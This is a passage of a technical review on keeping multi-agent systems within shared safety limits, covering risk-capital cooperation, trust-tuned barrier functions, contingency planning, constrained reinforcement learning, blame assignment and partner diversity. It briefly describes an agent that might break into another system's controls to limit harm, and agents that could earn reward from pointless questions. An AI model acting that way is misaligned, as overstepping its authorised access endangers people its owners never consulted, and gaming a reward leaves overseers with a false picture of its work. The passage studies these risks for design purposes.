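They use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, both get 0.75 points if they cooperate and 0.25 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who always defects gets at least 0.25 whatever the other does. The minimax value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee, is therefore 0.25.

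A strategy is safe if its average payoff against every opponent is at least the minimax value. It is ε-safe if its average payoff is never more than ε below that value. Here ε is an amount of payoff, not a probability.

In the first round, a player who cooperates with probability α can average 0.25·(1 − α), so any chance of cooperating puts some payoff at risk. Two players who insist on perfect safety therefore defect forever and get 0.25 a round instead of 0.75.

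A small risk can get them out of this. Suppose the agent cooperates occasionally and the partner responds by cooperating more. The agent now earns more than the minimax value, and it can put the surplus at risk in later rounds without falling below its original guarantee. Roman and colleagues call the amount it can afford to lose its risk capital. In the best case, its rate of cooperation grows each round by a factor of

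Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2

C is the gain from the partner's response divided by the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. If the gain is twice the loss, C is 2 and Φ is also 2. A starting risk of 0.01 then doubles each round, reaching 0.64 in the seventh round and full cooperation in the eighth. Starting at 0.001 takes only three more rounds.

The ARCTIC algorithm starts with no risk capital and plays as if its partner were an adversary. After each round, it adds its expected payoff minus the minimax value to its risk capital, which shrinks if the difference is negative. The more capital it has, the more weight it gives to the possibility that the partner will reward cooperation.

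Each simulation ran for 100 rounds, with 5% of actions chosen at random. ARCTIC reached its target level of cooperation within a few rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. It cooperated less than 10% of the time against a player who always defected. It took about 90 rounds to reach the target against a copy of itself, because both were cautious. The random actions probably helped the copies get started, since neither had any capital to make the first move.

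They also trained neural networks to play this way. The table gives the network's total score over 100 rounds. It would score 25 if both players always defected and 75 if both always cooperated.

| Partner | No starting capital | Full starting capital |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 24.8 | 24.6 |
| Copy of itself | 34.1 | 45.4 |
| Agent trained to promote cooperation | 57.8 | 56.2 |

Starting with full trust lowered ARCTIC's score against the adversary by only 0.2 points, because it withdrew that trust quickly, and raised its score by 11 points when it played with a copy of itself. The agent trained to promote cooperation had no such protection and scored 9.9 against the adversary, according to *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*.

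### What past gains cannot pay for

This method works well when losses are small and recoverable. Two delivery companies that share a loading bay could use it, since the worst either can do on a given day is make the other late.

A safety limit is different because the guarantee covers only average payoff, and A can break the limit while its average stays positive. Suppose A earns 2 points each evening by relying on B, but loses 150 if a cable burns out. After 99 good evenings and one burnt-out cable, A is still 48 points ahead. But it has broken the limit, and the neighbours who lost power got none of the 198 points A earned.

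The method also leaves the agent most exposed when it trusts its partner most. A partner who wants to do damage can cooperate until the agent has full capital and then defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent loses some points and becomes more careful, but on the power line the damage may be too great for later caution to help.

A good record of cooperation can still raise A's estimate of p, the chance that B will comply, but it should not raise ε, the amount of risk that the people exposed to a breach have agreed to accept. When a breach is irreversible, A should use that record only to estimate p.

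Even when the losses are recoverable, a partner can exploit the method without triggering its defences. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may settle for less than its fair share as long as it gets more than the minimax value. A partner who leaves it with 0.26 points a round can therefore keep the rest indefinitely. The algorithm also has to know the minimax value and recognize cooperation, which is much harder in traffic than in a game with two moves.

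Agents that meet only once have no later rounds in which to recover a loss. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyses this case with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Suppose the first player has a prediction of what the second will show. If she ignores it and picks at random, she averages 1 point less than the best reply, whether the prediction is right or wrong. If she follows it, she loses nothing when it is right but falls 2 points short when it is wrong. If she mixes the two strategies, her average shortfall when the prediction is right and her average shortfall when it is wrong still add up to 2, so she can reduce one only by increasing the other.

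With several partners, the agent can set its level of suspicion separately for each one. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), for example, assumes that each opponent will play to hurt the agent with some fixed probability and otherwise act in its own interest. It also allows a model learned from an opponent's past behaviour to replace the worst case, but the agent is then once again relying on that behaviour instead of guarding against the worst case.

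### Adjusting the margin to a partner's conduct

Robots can adjust their trust continuously while they move. A control barrier function lets the safety margin h fall at a rate of at most α·h, so a larger α lets the robot approach others faster. In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022), each robot raises α for neighbours that behave well and lowers it for those that don't.

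The robot gives each neighbour two scores between 0 and 1. The margin score, m, is higher when the neighbour's movement leaves the robot more room to satisfy its safety condition. The direction score, s, is higher when the neighbour turns away from its expected path in a way that makes a collision less likely. If m₀ is the margin score that the robot wants, its trust is

(m − m₀)·s when m is at least m₀

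(m − m₀)·(1 − s) when m is below m₀

Suppose m₀ is 0.5. A neighbour that scores 0.8 for margin and 0.9 for direction gets a trust of 0.27, so α rises. A neighbour that scores 0.3 for margin and 0.2 for direction gets a trust of −0.16, so α falls.

The two boats that must stay 15 metres apart illustrate the effect. When they are 18 metres apart and B can approach at 2 metres per second, A's permitted speed depends on α as follows.

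| α, per second | A's highest forward speed at 18 m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | must reverse at 0.63 m/s |
| 1 | 0.75 m/s |
| 2 | 2 m/s (full speed) |

At 15 metres, h is zero, so A must reverse at 2 metres per second whatever α is. Trust changes how early A slows down but doesn't change the 15-metre limit.

Parwana and colleagues simulated three cooperative robots crossing an area with one robot that chased them and two that did not react to the others. With adjustable α, the three robots stayed close to their intended paths and reached their goals. With α fixed at its cautious starting value, they were pushed off course and did not reach their goals. This was a single scenario, and the robots planned only for neighbours' velocities changing by up to 10% per 0.05-second step, although larger changes were physically possible.

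The proof that the limit holds also assumes that the robot can accelerate and brake as hard as it needs to. Since real robots can't, a hostile partner B can behave well until A's α is high, let A come close at full speed, and then turn towards A when it can no longer stop in time. Designers can prevent this by capping α low enough that A could still escape B's worst move with its real brakes.

A robot can also exploit the same controller in the opposite way, by driving aggressively. A keeps further away from neighbours it distrusts, so an aggressive robot gets more room than a polite one. Lower trust keeps A safe, but it also rewards the aggression that caused it. Someone other than A has to penalize the aggressive robot, as with the fifth fishing boat.

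*Trust-MARL* (2025), a method for merging onto motorways, keeps a running trust score for each neighbouring car. The agent drives defensively when the score is below a threshold, and yields or opens a gap when it is above. Suppose each new action counts for 10% of the score and the threshold is 0.5. A car with a perfect record would have to behave badly seven times in a row before the agent became defensive, and one that misbehaved every third time would never fall below the threshold. For a safety limit, trust should fall much faster than it rises. The method also counts an action as cooperative if it helps the agent reach its own goal, but a car can help the agent while endangering someone else.

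### Plans that keep a safe branch open

An agent can often wait a moment instead of deciding whom to trust. Suppose a pedestrian in the middle of the road might continue to the right or turn back to the left. A driver could guess the likelier direction and risk hitting her, or stop because she might go either way. Most drivers slow down and wait to see which way she goes.

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a planning method. The car makes one plan for each intention the pedestrian might have, and each plan must be safe if she has that intention. All the plans must begin with the same actions, up to a branching time when the car expects to know her intention. Among the sets of plans that meet these conditions, the car looks for the one with the lowest average cost, weighted by how likely each intention is.

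The simulations covered a jaywalking pedestrian and a motorway overtaking manoeuvre, each from 70 starting positions. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which each failed in less than 1% of runs. The branching plans also scored better on the planning objective than plans made as if the uncertainty would never go away.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a car that branches too early commits itself before it knows enough, while one that branches too late has to keep every option open for longer and drives too cautiously. One safe approach is to calculate the last moment at which the car can still continue safely for every possible intention.

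With several partners, their intentions may become clear at different times. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two pedestrians a separate branching time. The robot got past both safely in 94 of 100 simulations, compared with 66 when it used a single branching time. In some of the failures, the robot had not prepared for the second pedestrian and stopped with no way through. In others, the planner's calculations had not converged on a consistent plan near the edge of the safe region, and the robot broke the limit. Planning each step took 0.46 seconds on average, but each step lasted only 0.2 seconds, so the method would need to be faster to run on a real robot.

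These plans depend on the partner revealing its intention, and a partner may have reasons not to. A driver who wants to go first can stay ambiguous, since the car will hold back as long as both branches are open. A more dangerous driver can fake an intention, wait for the car to commit to a branch, and then do the opposite.

An agent can protect itself by preparing for what the others could do as well as what they seem to want. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, describe a planner for cars that cannot see the whole road. It accepts a stretch of driving only if it passes two tests:

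1. The stretch is free of collisions if everyone does what the planner predicts.
2. From the end of it, the car can still reach a safe stop whatever the others do, including any that it cannot see.

If no stretch passes, the car carries out the safe stop it checked in the previous cycle. It therefore always has a safe stop ready, provided it had one at the start.

The test case was a car approaching the top of a hill at about 15 metres per second. The car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop, but near the top it can see only 15 metres ahead. To be able to stop for a stationary car just out of sight, it must slow to about 11 metres per second.

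| Planner | What it did at the hill |
|---|---|
| Predicts only the cars it can see | Kept its speed and could not stop for the hidden car |
| The same, with a safety filter | Braked hard at the last moment, even when the road was clear |
| Checks both conditions in advance | Slowed down early and could stop for the hidden car |

The planner works without information about anyone's intentions, so a feint does not help a hostile driver much. But in practice "whatever the others do" has limits. The researchers assume that others obey traffic rules and, in this test, that no hidden car is driving towards the hill on the wrong side. The planner must also correctly detect everything in its line of sight.

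### When the limit will be broken anyway

All of these methods need a safe option to begin with. For instance, the safety filter in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) should never bring a car into a state where a collision is unavoidable, but it assumes that the cars start in a state where they can avoid one. Other agents can also take the safe option away. Parwana and colleagues describe a robot that has no escape route because adversaries surround it. Its software can keep finding permitted actions only by raising α, until the margin reaches zero and the robots collide.

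Suppose B is drawing 12 units from the 10-unit line and A can't stop it. The line is overloaded even if A draws nothing, so A's owner might ask why A shouldn't at least charge the car.

One reason is that a worse breach usually does more harm. The heat in a power line grows with the square of the current. At 12 units of current, the heat is 44% above its level at the 10-unit limit, and if A adds 2 units, it is 96% above. At 12 units, the line may last long enough for someone to disconnect B.

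A could also be wrong. If it is 95% sure that B will draw 12 units, there is a 5% chance that B will draw less, and A's restraint may then determine whether the line survives. Agents that give up restraint too easily can also make their own forecasts come true. If A and B each draw 7 units because they expect the other to overload the line, they overload it together, although it could have carried 5 units for each of them.

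If A drops the limit whenever a breach looks certain, others may also learn that they can get A to drop it by making a breach look certain.

Restraint means giving something up, and it can be pointless once the outcome is settled. If a breaker will cut everyone off in ten seconds whatever A does, and the extra load will damage nothing, A's owner loses a little charge and no one benefits. But A will rarely know this with confidence, and ten seconds of charging is worth very little.

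Limiting the harm may require action as well as restraint. A car travelling at 15 m/s that finds an obstacle 10 metres ahead cannot stop in time if it brakes at 5 m/s², but braking still cuts its speed at impact to 11 m/s and removes 44% of the energy of the crash. A safety filter in this situation should therefore do more than report "no permitted action". It should instruct the car to make the breach as small as possible.

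Limiting the harm serves the purpose of the original limit, which was to prevent that harm. But this reasoning can justify almost any action. An agent with network access might break into B's controls and shut B down, without knowing that B is running medical equipment. Designers should therefore restrict the agent to actions that its owners have already authorized and that break no other limit. An emergency action, like a fallback state, must also stay safe if every agent takes it at once.

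A should also warn others, because they may have options that it lacks. The line's operator can disconnect B, and a pedestrian who hears a horn can jump back. A warning takes little effort, but it should not delay A's own response. If a car's software takes one second to compose a message, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time.

A should first warn those who can prevent or reduce the breach, such as the operator, and then anyone who needs to get out of the way. If A tells every driver on the street that the line is about to fail, they may all start charging while they can, just as news that a fishery is about to collapse may send every boat out to sea.

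In its warning, A should state what is about to happen, how soon, and what it is doing about it. A then has to do what it said. If it reports that it has stopped drawing power and then starts again, the operator may still assume that A's load is zero and disconnect too little.

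## Training agents to keep a shared limit

A programmer who writes a rule such as "draw 2 units until B settles" has to foresee the situations where it will apply. Designers can instead let agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The result is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. The environment is usually a simulator because agents make many mistakes before they improve.

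### Constrained Markov games

In a Markov game, all the agents act at each time step. Their joint action and the current state determine the reward and the chances of each possible next state. One run from start to finish is called an episode. A constrained Markov game adds a cost, which measures how badly the agents break the limit, and a budget d for that cost. The agents look for policies that

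maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

J_R is the average total reward per episode, and J_C is the average total cost. On the ten-unit line, the cost could be how far the load exceeds 10 units, added up over an evening.

The most common method gives the cost a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agents train on their reward minus λ times the cost. After each batch of episodes, the training program updates the price:

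new λ = max { 0, λ + η·(J_C − d) }

The constant η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose d is 1, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. If the agents' average cost is 6, λ rises to 0.5. If that brings the cost down to 3, λ rises again to 0.7. λ stops rising when the average cost reaches 1, and falls if the cost drops below that.

This penalty rises until the agents stay within the limit, so it doesn't have to be set correctly from the start, as a fixed penalty does. It works like the price in Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's method. As in that method, the agents can break the limit while the penalty is settling, but this does no harm in a simulator.

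### What an average limit allows

An average cost of 1 per evening could mean 99 evenings without an overload and one with a cost of 100. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) point out in *HMARL-CBF* that a limit on average cost makes agents safe only in a statistical sense, while a safety-critical system has to satisfy its limits at every moment. Many such limits also discount later costs. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a breach at step 100 counts only 37% as much as the same breach at the start.

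A budget of zero would rule out breaches in principle, because the cost is never negative and so averages zero only if there are no breaches. But λ could then never fall, and every breach, including those caused by random exploration, would raise it. The agents might learn that the safest policy is to give up on the task.

With several agents, there may also be no value of λ that leads to the best safe policy. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two agents that each choose option 1 or option 2 and share the reward. The average cost must not exceed ½.

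| Choices | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One chooses 1, the other 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |

When λ is below 1, the agents do best if both always choose 2, which puts them at twice the limit. When λ is above 1, they do best if both always choose 1, for a reward of 3. So λ hovers around 1, and whether the final policy is safe may depend on when training stops.

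The agents could earn 3.09 within the limit if each independently chose option 2 about 71% of the time, but no value of the multiplier makes that their best policy. If they could both see the same coin flip, they could both choose 2 on heads and 1 on tails, which would earn them an average of 3.5 and keep them exactly at the limit of ½. A single agent controlling both choices could do this without a shared coin, which is why the multiplier method has a firmer basis for one agent than for several.

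### Starting from a safe joint strategy

Even finding one safe joint strategy can be hard. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, cite a 1986 proof that this problem can be NP-hard, even when each player's safe choices form a simple range once the others' choices are fixed. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method.

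They therefore assume that the agents start from a safe joint strategy, and study how to improve it without leaving the safe region. Their method works for potential games, in which a single function rises or falls by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Any game with a shared reward is a potential game. So is the ten-unit line if A loses ½(7 − a)² points and B loses ½(7 − b)², because neither agent's draw affects the other's loss.

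Each agent adds a term to its payoff that falls without limit as the spare capacity runs out. For the line, it is

η·log(10 − a − b)

If η is 0.1 and both agents start at 2 units, they increase their draws, slow down as the spare capacity shrinks, and settle at about 4.98 units each. They never overload the line, because the method also shortens their steps near the limit. With the price that started at zero, they overloaded it in every round.

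Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that the agents get within any chosen distance of an equilibrium, though halving that distance can take eight times as many rounds. The proof covers games with a single decision and requires each agent to know exactly how a small change in its action would affect its payoff and the limit.

For games with a sequence of decisions, Alatur and colleagues also start from a safe policy. In each round, every agent works out how much it could gain by changing its own policy without breaking the limit, and only the agent with the most to gain changes. This reaches an approximate equilibrium, but the agents have to coordinate their turns.

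Guarantees are weaker for larger problems. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each agent its own limit and let it share private data only with its neighbours. Finding the best joint policy is still NP-hard, so they prove only that the agents approach a point where small changes no longer help.

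### The blame problem

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced two methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, that later work often uses for comparison. In MACPO, the agents update their policies one at a time, each allowing for the changes that earlier agents made. An agent takes a small step that should raise the reward and keep the cost within its limit. If no such step exists, it takes one that only reduces the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian also updates the agents in turn but uses multipliers to penalize the cost.

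When the limit is shared, both methods give every agent the same cost signal, which does not identify whose action mattered. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots pushing a payload towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If the payload hits the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, the two that were pushing usefully also learn to hold back, and the team stalls.

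With enough experience, a robot could learn that its own actions have little effect on the penalty. But this takes a long time, because the other robots' actions obscure the effects of its own.

SafeDiSTL gives each robot a separate share of the cost:

1. Write the limit as a formula, such as "the payload always stays clear of the obstacles", and find the smallest margin during the episode. If the margin is negative, its size is the cost of the episode.
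2. Charge that cost to the moments when the breach became worse than it had been before.
3. Work back through the simulator's equations to find how much a small change in each robot's action at each moment would have changed the smallest margin. This is the robot's sensitivity.
4. Divide each moment's charge among the robots in proportion to their sensitivities at that moment.
5. Train each robot on the shared reward minus λ times its own share of the cost.
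6. Update λ using the team's whole cost.

Suppose the payload breaks the limit by 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4 centimetres at five successive moments. The penalty at each moment is the increase in the worst breach so far, so the penalties are 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst breach of 4. If the three robots' sensitivities at the third moment are 6, 3 and 1, their shares of that moment's penalty are 60%, 30% and 10%. SafeDiSTL multiplies these shares by the number of robots to keep the average penalty at 2, so the robots' penalties are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6.

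The sensitivity measures how strongly an action affects the margin, but not whether it helps or harms. A robot pushing the payload hard away from the obstacle can therefore be assigned most of the cost. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam list this as a limitation. They also note that dividing the cost this way can bias the learning signal, even though the shares add up correctly.

### How well SafeDiSTL works

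The method was tested in simulation on three tasks. In the first, three robots push a package past obstacles to a goal. In the second, four agents pass through gaps in two barriers and must stay close enough to keep their communication network connected. In the third, agents in six districts control how much traffic enters a shared city centre, where traffic nearly stops if too many vehicles get in.

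The table gives averages over six training runs. For the first two tasks, it shows how often the agents reached the goal without breaking the shared limit. For traffic, it shows completed trips as a percentage of those completed by agents trained without a limit.

| Task | No limit | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, one obstacle | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| Package, two obstacles | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
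| Package, three obstacles | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Staying connected | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Traffic | 100% | 48% | 43% | 71% |

SafeDiSTL did better than both earlier methods on every task, but its agents still often broke the limit. With three obstacles, the package stayed clear in only 17% of episodes, compared with 21% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. In the second task, the agents lost their connection in 45% of episodes. In traffic, they spent 0.3% as much time above the limit as agents trained without a limit.

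To see how much blame assignment contributed, the researchers also trained agents that shared the blame equally but kept the same cost, based on the worst breach. With one obstacle, these agents succeeded in 0.2% of episodes, or 5.6% with a different way of updating λ. They usually kept the package clear but hardly ever got it to the goal, like the stalled team in the example. In the second task, they succeeded in at most 2.6% of episodes.

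Blame assignment therefore explains most of the gain in those two tasks, but not in traffic. In traffic, one version that assigned blame equally completed 79% of trips, more than SafeDiSTL, and still spent very little time above the limit.

SafeDiSTL also needs a simulator with equations it can differentiate, which are hard to obtain when objects collide or slide. The alternative is to estimate the derivatives by rerunning the simulator with slightly different actions. Three robots that each choose two numbers at 500 time steps would need about 3,000 reruns per episode. The researchers have not yet tried the method on real robots.

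### Learning who should give way

An agent should sometimes give way even when another agent has more influence over the breach. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two delivery robots at the ends of a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. Either could wait, but the team loses less if the empty robot does. In this example, both robots wait when they face the same penalty.

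Their method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier for the shared limit and learns what share ρ of the penalty each agent should bear. With N agents, agent i trains on

reward − N·λ·ρᵢ·cost

On the ten-unit line, if A's share is 75% and B's is 25%, A gives up 3 of the 4 units they are short and B gives up 1. A then draws 4 units and B draws 6, so the total is still 10. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, changing the shares moves the agents from one generalised Nash equilibrium to another while the total cost stays at its budget.

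To choose the shares, LiRA saves the agents partway through training and runs several short trials from that point. It uses the trials to estimate how changing the shares would affect the agents' total reward, and adjusts the shares accordingly. It then discards the trials and continues training from the saved point.

In four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, agents trained with LiRA earned up to 29% more total reward than agents trained with equal penalties or with a separate multiplier for each agent. In one task, three buildings shared a limit on electricity. Two had been cooling more than they needed to, and LiRA gave them a larger share of the penalty. Both cooled less and became more comfortable, and the district used less electricity.

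Learned shares don't always help. On the ten-unit line, A and B together lose 4 points with an equal split and 5 with the 75–25 split, so LiRA could not improve on the equal split.

LiRA is close to negotiation, but it settles the shares during training, and the agents exchange no messages. To train agents to negotiate as they go, designers can treat a message as another action and let the other agents observe it. Three precautions follow from the ways agreements fail:

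- Base the cost on what the agents do, so that promising 4 units and drawing 7 gains nothing.
- Drop some messages during training, so that agents learn to wait for confirmation.
- Use a fixed format, because a code that two agents invent together means nothing to a third.

Agents built on language models already share a language, which may reduce the need for such training. In the dining philosophers tests, enough rounds of messages ended the deadlocks without further training.

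### Training against an adversary

To train an agent for the worst case, designers can pair it with an adversary that earns points for making it break the limit. On the ten-unit line, the adversary learns to draw all 8 units that its equipment allows, and A learns to draw 2. But if the simulator lets the adversary draw only 7, A learns to draw 3 and may overload the real line. Even when the simulator is accurate, A prepares only for the attacks that the adversary finds, whereas a reachability calculation covers every move within the bound.

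Another difficulty is that an adversary can sabotage a cooperative task. If two robots have to carry a table, for example, the adversary can drop its end. The other robot then fails whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful about real partners. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reviews attempts to prevent this sabotage, such as restricting the adversary to behaviour that a generative model produces. Its own solution uses opponent shaping, in which one agent's training accounts for how another will learn from it.

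Agents seem harder to exploit when they train with adversaries that learn rather than a fixed one. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies groups in which some agents try to take more than their fair share. It trains a new free-rider to exploit the finished policy and measures the free-rider's gain on a scale where 1 means no advantage. The free-rider scored about 1.2 to 1.5 against agents trained with learning adversaries, and 1.8 to 2.2 against agents trained with a fixed one. Training with several learning adversaries instead of one made little difference.

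A lone free-rider did the most damage. When two or more agents free-rode, they had less cooperation to exploit and gained almost nothing. On a power line, more free-riders do more damage, because each agent that ignores the limit adds to the load. The experiment measured fairness, so it is only indirect evidence about safety limits.

### Private conventions

Agents that train together learn to rely on each other without anyone telling them to. In self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself, the copies settle into a convention, which can be arbitrary.

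Suppose a designer trains two pairs of agents separately on the ten-unit line. In the first pair, agent A learns to draw 6 units and agent B learns to draw 4. In the second pair, A learns to draw 4 and B learns to draw 6. Both pairs use the whole line and never overload it. But if A from the first pair is matched with B from the second, they draw 12 units and overload the line, while the other two draw 8 and waste 2. The designer would not find either problem by testing only the original pairs.

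*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) notes that separate training runs often end in incompatible conventions like these. In *PopGen* (2026), agents trained by self-play earned nothing with their worst partners in two cooperative tasks. Agents trained together to be safe also rely on one another, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found that safety costs rise when an attacker compromises some of them.

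One remedy is to discourage arbitrary conventions. A method called Other-Play does this by using the symmetries of a task, such as left and right being interchangeable. If training keeps swapping which agent is A and which is B, a split of 6 and 4 stops working, but an equal split still works. The method is less useful when two robots meet at a doorway, because one has to go first and a perfectly symmetrical rule cannot determine which.

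Designers can also agree on a convention and publish it. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* gives the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that strangers can play together by agreeing to use a known set of conventions. Aircraft with TCAS likewise follow a shared rule about transponder addresses.

### Training with varied partners

When designers cannot choose an agent's partners or their conventions, they can train the agent with many different partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which designers first create a population of partners and then train the agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

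Researchers make the partners different in several ways. Fictitious Co-Play trains several pairs from different random starting points and saves copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, so that some partners are clumsy and others skilled. Other methods give partners random extra rewards so that they develop different habits. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) penalizes partners for entering certain states, which leads them to find other ways of cooperating.

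A population of training partners can be large without being varied. In *PopGen*'s cooking task, most of the partners from self-play and Fictitious Co-Play just fetched onions. Agents trained with these partners, or with partners from one other method, almost never loaded an onion themselves. Agents trained with *PopGen*'s more varied population took on whichever jobs their partner left undone, and their reward with the worst partner rose as the population grew.

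Varying the environment also helps, though it makes training harder. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to vary partners and environments together performed poorly with standard models, and looks for techniques that can handle both.

No training population covers every partner the agent will meet. *CooT* (2025) notes that most of these methods need a lot of training and some fail when a partner does something new. Its agent instead learns to adapt to a partner from a few examples of that partner's behaviour. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), the agent tries a few strategies on a new partner to find out which conventions that partner can follow.

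Under a safety limit, such a trial has to be safe even if the partner responds badly. A can safely draw 2 units to see what B does, but it cannot safely draw 7 to test whether B will draw less.

These studies mostly measure how well the agents do the task, and a good average score across many partners can hide a dangerous combination. Suppose A always draws 5 units and trains with 30 partners. Twenty-nine draw 5 or less, and one draws 8. The line overloads by 3 units in every episode with that partner, but the average overload across all 30 partners is 0.1. If the budget is 0.1, A meets it and λ stops rising. Designers should therefore give each partner its own budget and multiplier.

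Training with varied partners makes agent A more cautious. If A cannot tell its partners apart before it draws, it must draw 2 units with all of them to be safe with the one that takes 8. It then plans for the worst case instead of relying on its partner. A can do better only if it can recognize its partner in time, which is a reason to let it observe B's past behaviour during training.

### Learning when to wait or ask

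To train an agent to defer, designers can add "wait" and "ask" to its actions and assign each a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for asking a question and 100 for a breach. Asking is then worthwhile when acting alone has more than a 1% chance of causing a breach, assuming that the answer prevents it. In general, that threshold is the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a breach.

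If asking a question carries no penalty, the agent learns to ask about everything. If it carries a 5-point penalty, the agent takes risks of up to 5% without asking. The penalty for asking therefore has to match the risk the owners have agreed to tolerate. If λ sets the penalty for a breach, the threshold for asking changes as λ changes during training, so designers should check the threshold again when training ends.

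The simulator needs realistic delays. An agent that always gets an instant answer in training learns that questions take little time, and has no reason to prepare for a power cut in which hundreds of others ask at once. Training should also penalize waiting by an amount that depends on where the agent waits, so that it learns to stop before a level crossing instead of on it.

Rewarding questions directly would encourage pointless ones. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's questions in *HiL-Bench* were not about missing information, so an agent rewarded for asking could get a high reward without learning anything useful. It is better to penalize each question and reward only the result.

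### Learned penalties or a safety filter

An agent trained with a penalty for breaching the limit learns to avoid breaches but can still commit them. A safety filter, such as one based on a control barrier function, checks each action before the agent takes it. Designers can combine the two methods by training a policy to choose where the agent goes and using a filter to restrict how it moves.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this with simulated vehicles and drones in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*. A learned policy gives each agent a nearby point to head for, and a fixed controller filters out any part of the movement that would break a limit. The table compares a simple controller that heads straight for the goal, the same simple controller with the filter, and the full method. "Safe" is the percentage of agents that never broke a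 limit, and "successful" is the percentage that also reached their goals.

| Task | Straight to the goal | With the filter | With the filter and learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over several goals | 32% safe, 32% successful | 98% safe, 49% successful | 99.8% safe, 87% successful |
| Reaching assigned goals | 62% safe, 60% successful | 99% safe, 71% successful | 99.7% safe, 72% successful |
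| Simple drones | 74% safe, 40% successful | 99.6% safe, 43% successful | 99.8% safe, 94% successful |

The filter provided nearly all the safety. Learning helped agents reach their goals in two of these tasks, where the filter alone often left them stuck or on poor routes. When each agent already had its own goal, learning made almost no difference.

Guo and colleagues also compared their method with learned penalties, including MAPPO-Lagrangian. The agents with penalties were unsafe early in training, while the filter kept violations below 2% throughout. After training with three agents and three obstacles, the filtered agents stayed safe in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles in the same space, but the agents with learned penalties did not.

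The remaining violations occurred because the controller acts in steps, considers only the nearest neighbours and cannot see everything, none of which the proof covers. The proof also assumes that every agent runs the same controller, and the safety margin between two approaching agents assumes that both will brake. If they are closing at 4 m/s and each can brake at 2 m/s², they need 2 metres to stop closing when both brake and 4 metres when only one does. Agents with this filter therefore rely on each other to brake, even though the filter is a fixed rule and not learned.

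Ahmad and colleagues also put a barrier-function filter under a learned policy. Their agents learn skills and when to use them, and the filter applies whenever they carry one out. In simulated traffic, success and safety rates were at least 95%, well above those of the earlier methods they tested but short of the complete safety their theorem guarantees under its assumptions.

Filters can also slow training. Guo and colleagues' controller, which uses a direct formula, trained in 8 to 10 hours, while a filter that solved an optimization problem at every step took more than five days. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, report that deadlock and situations with no permitted action remain open problems for strict filters.

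A penalty needs only a measurement afterwards of how far the agents exceeded the limit, but a filter needs a model of how actions affect it. Designers usually have such a model for moving vehicles but may lack one for a fishery. When a model is available, designers should use the filter to enforce the limit and use learning to improve performance within it. They should also penalize the policy for proposing actions that the filter has to correct. Otherwise the policy can learn to head straight for other agents because the filter always stops it in time, and it will keep heading for them if the filter fails.

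## Testing an agent with partners who do not cooperate

Two copies of an agent that relies on equal shares will each draw 5 units from the ten-unit line and never overload it. If one of them is paired with a B that draws 8 units, the total is 13 and the line overloads. Two copies of a worst-case agent each draw only 2 units and leave 6 unused, but either copy can share the line with any B that draws at most 8 without overloading it. Testing agents only with copies of themselves can therefore rank the riskier agent first. Even an agent that has trained with varied partners needs to be tested with partners it has never encountered.

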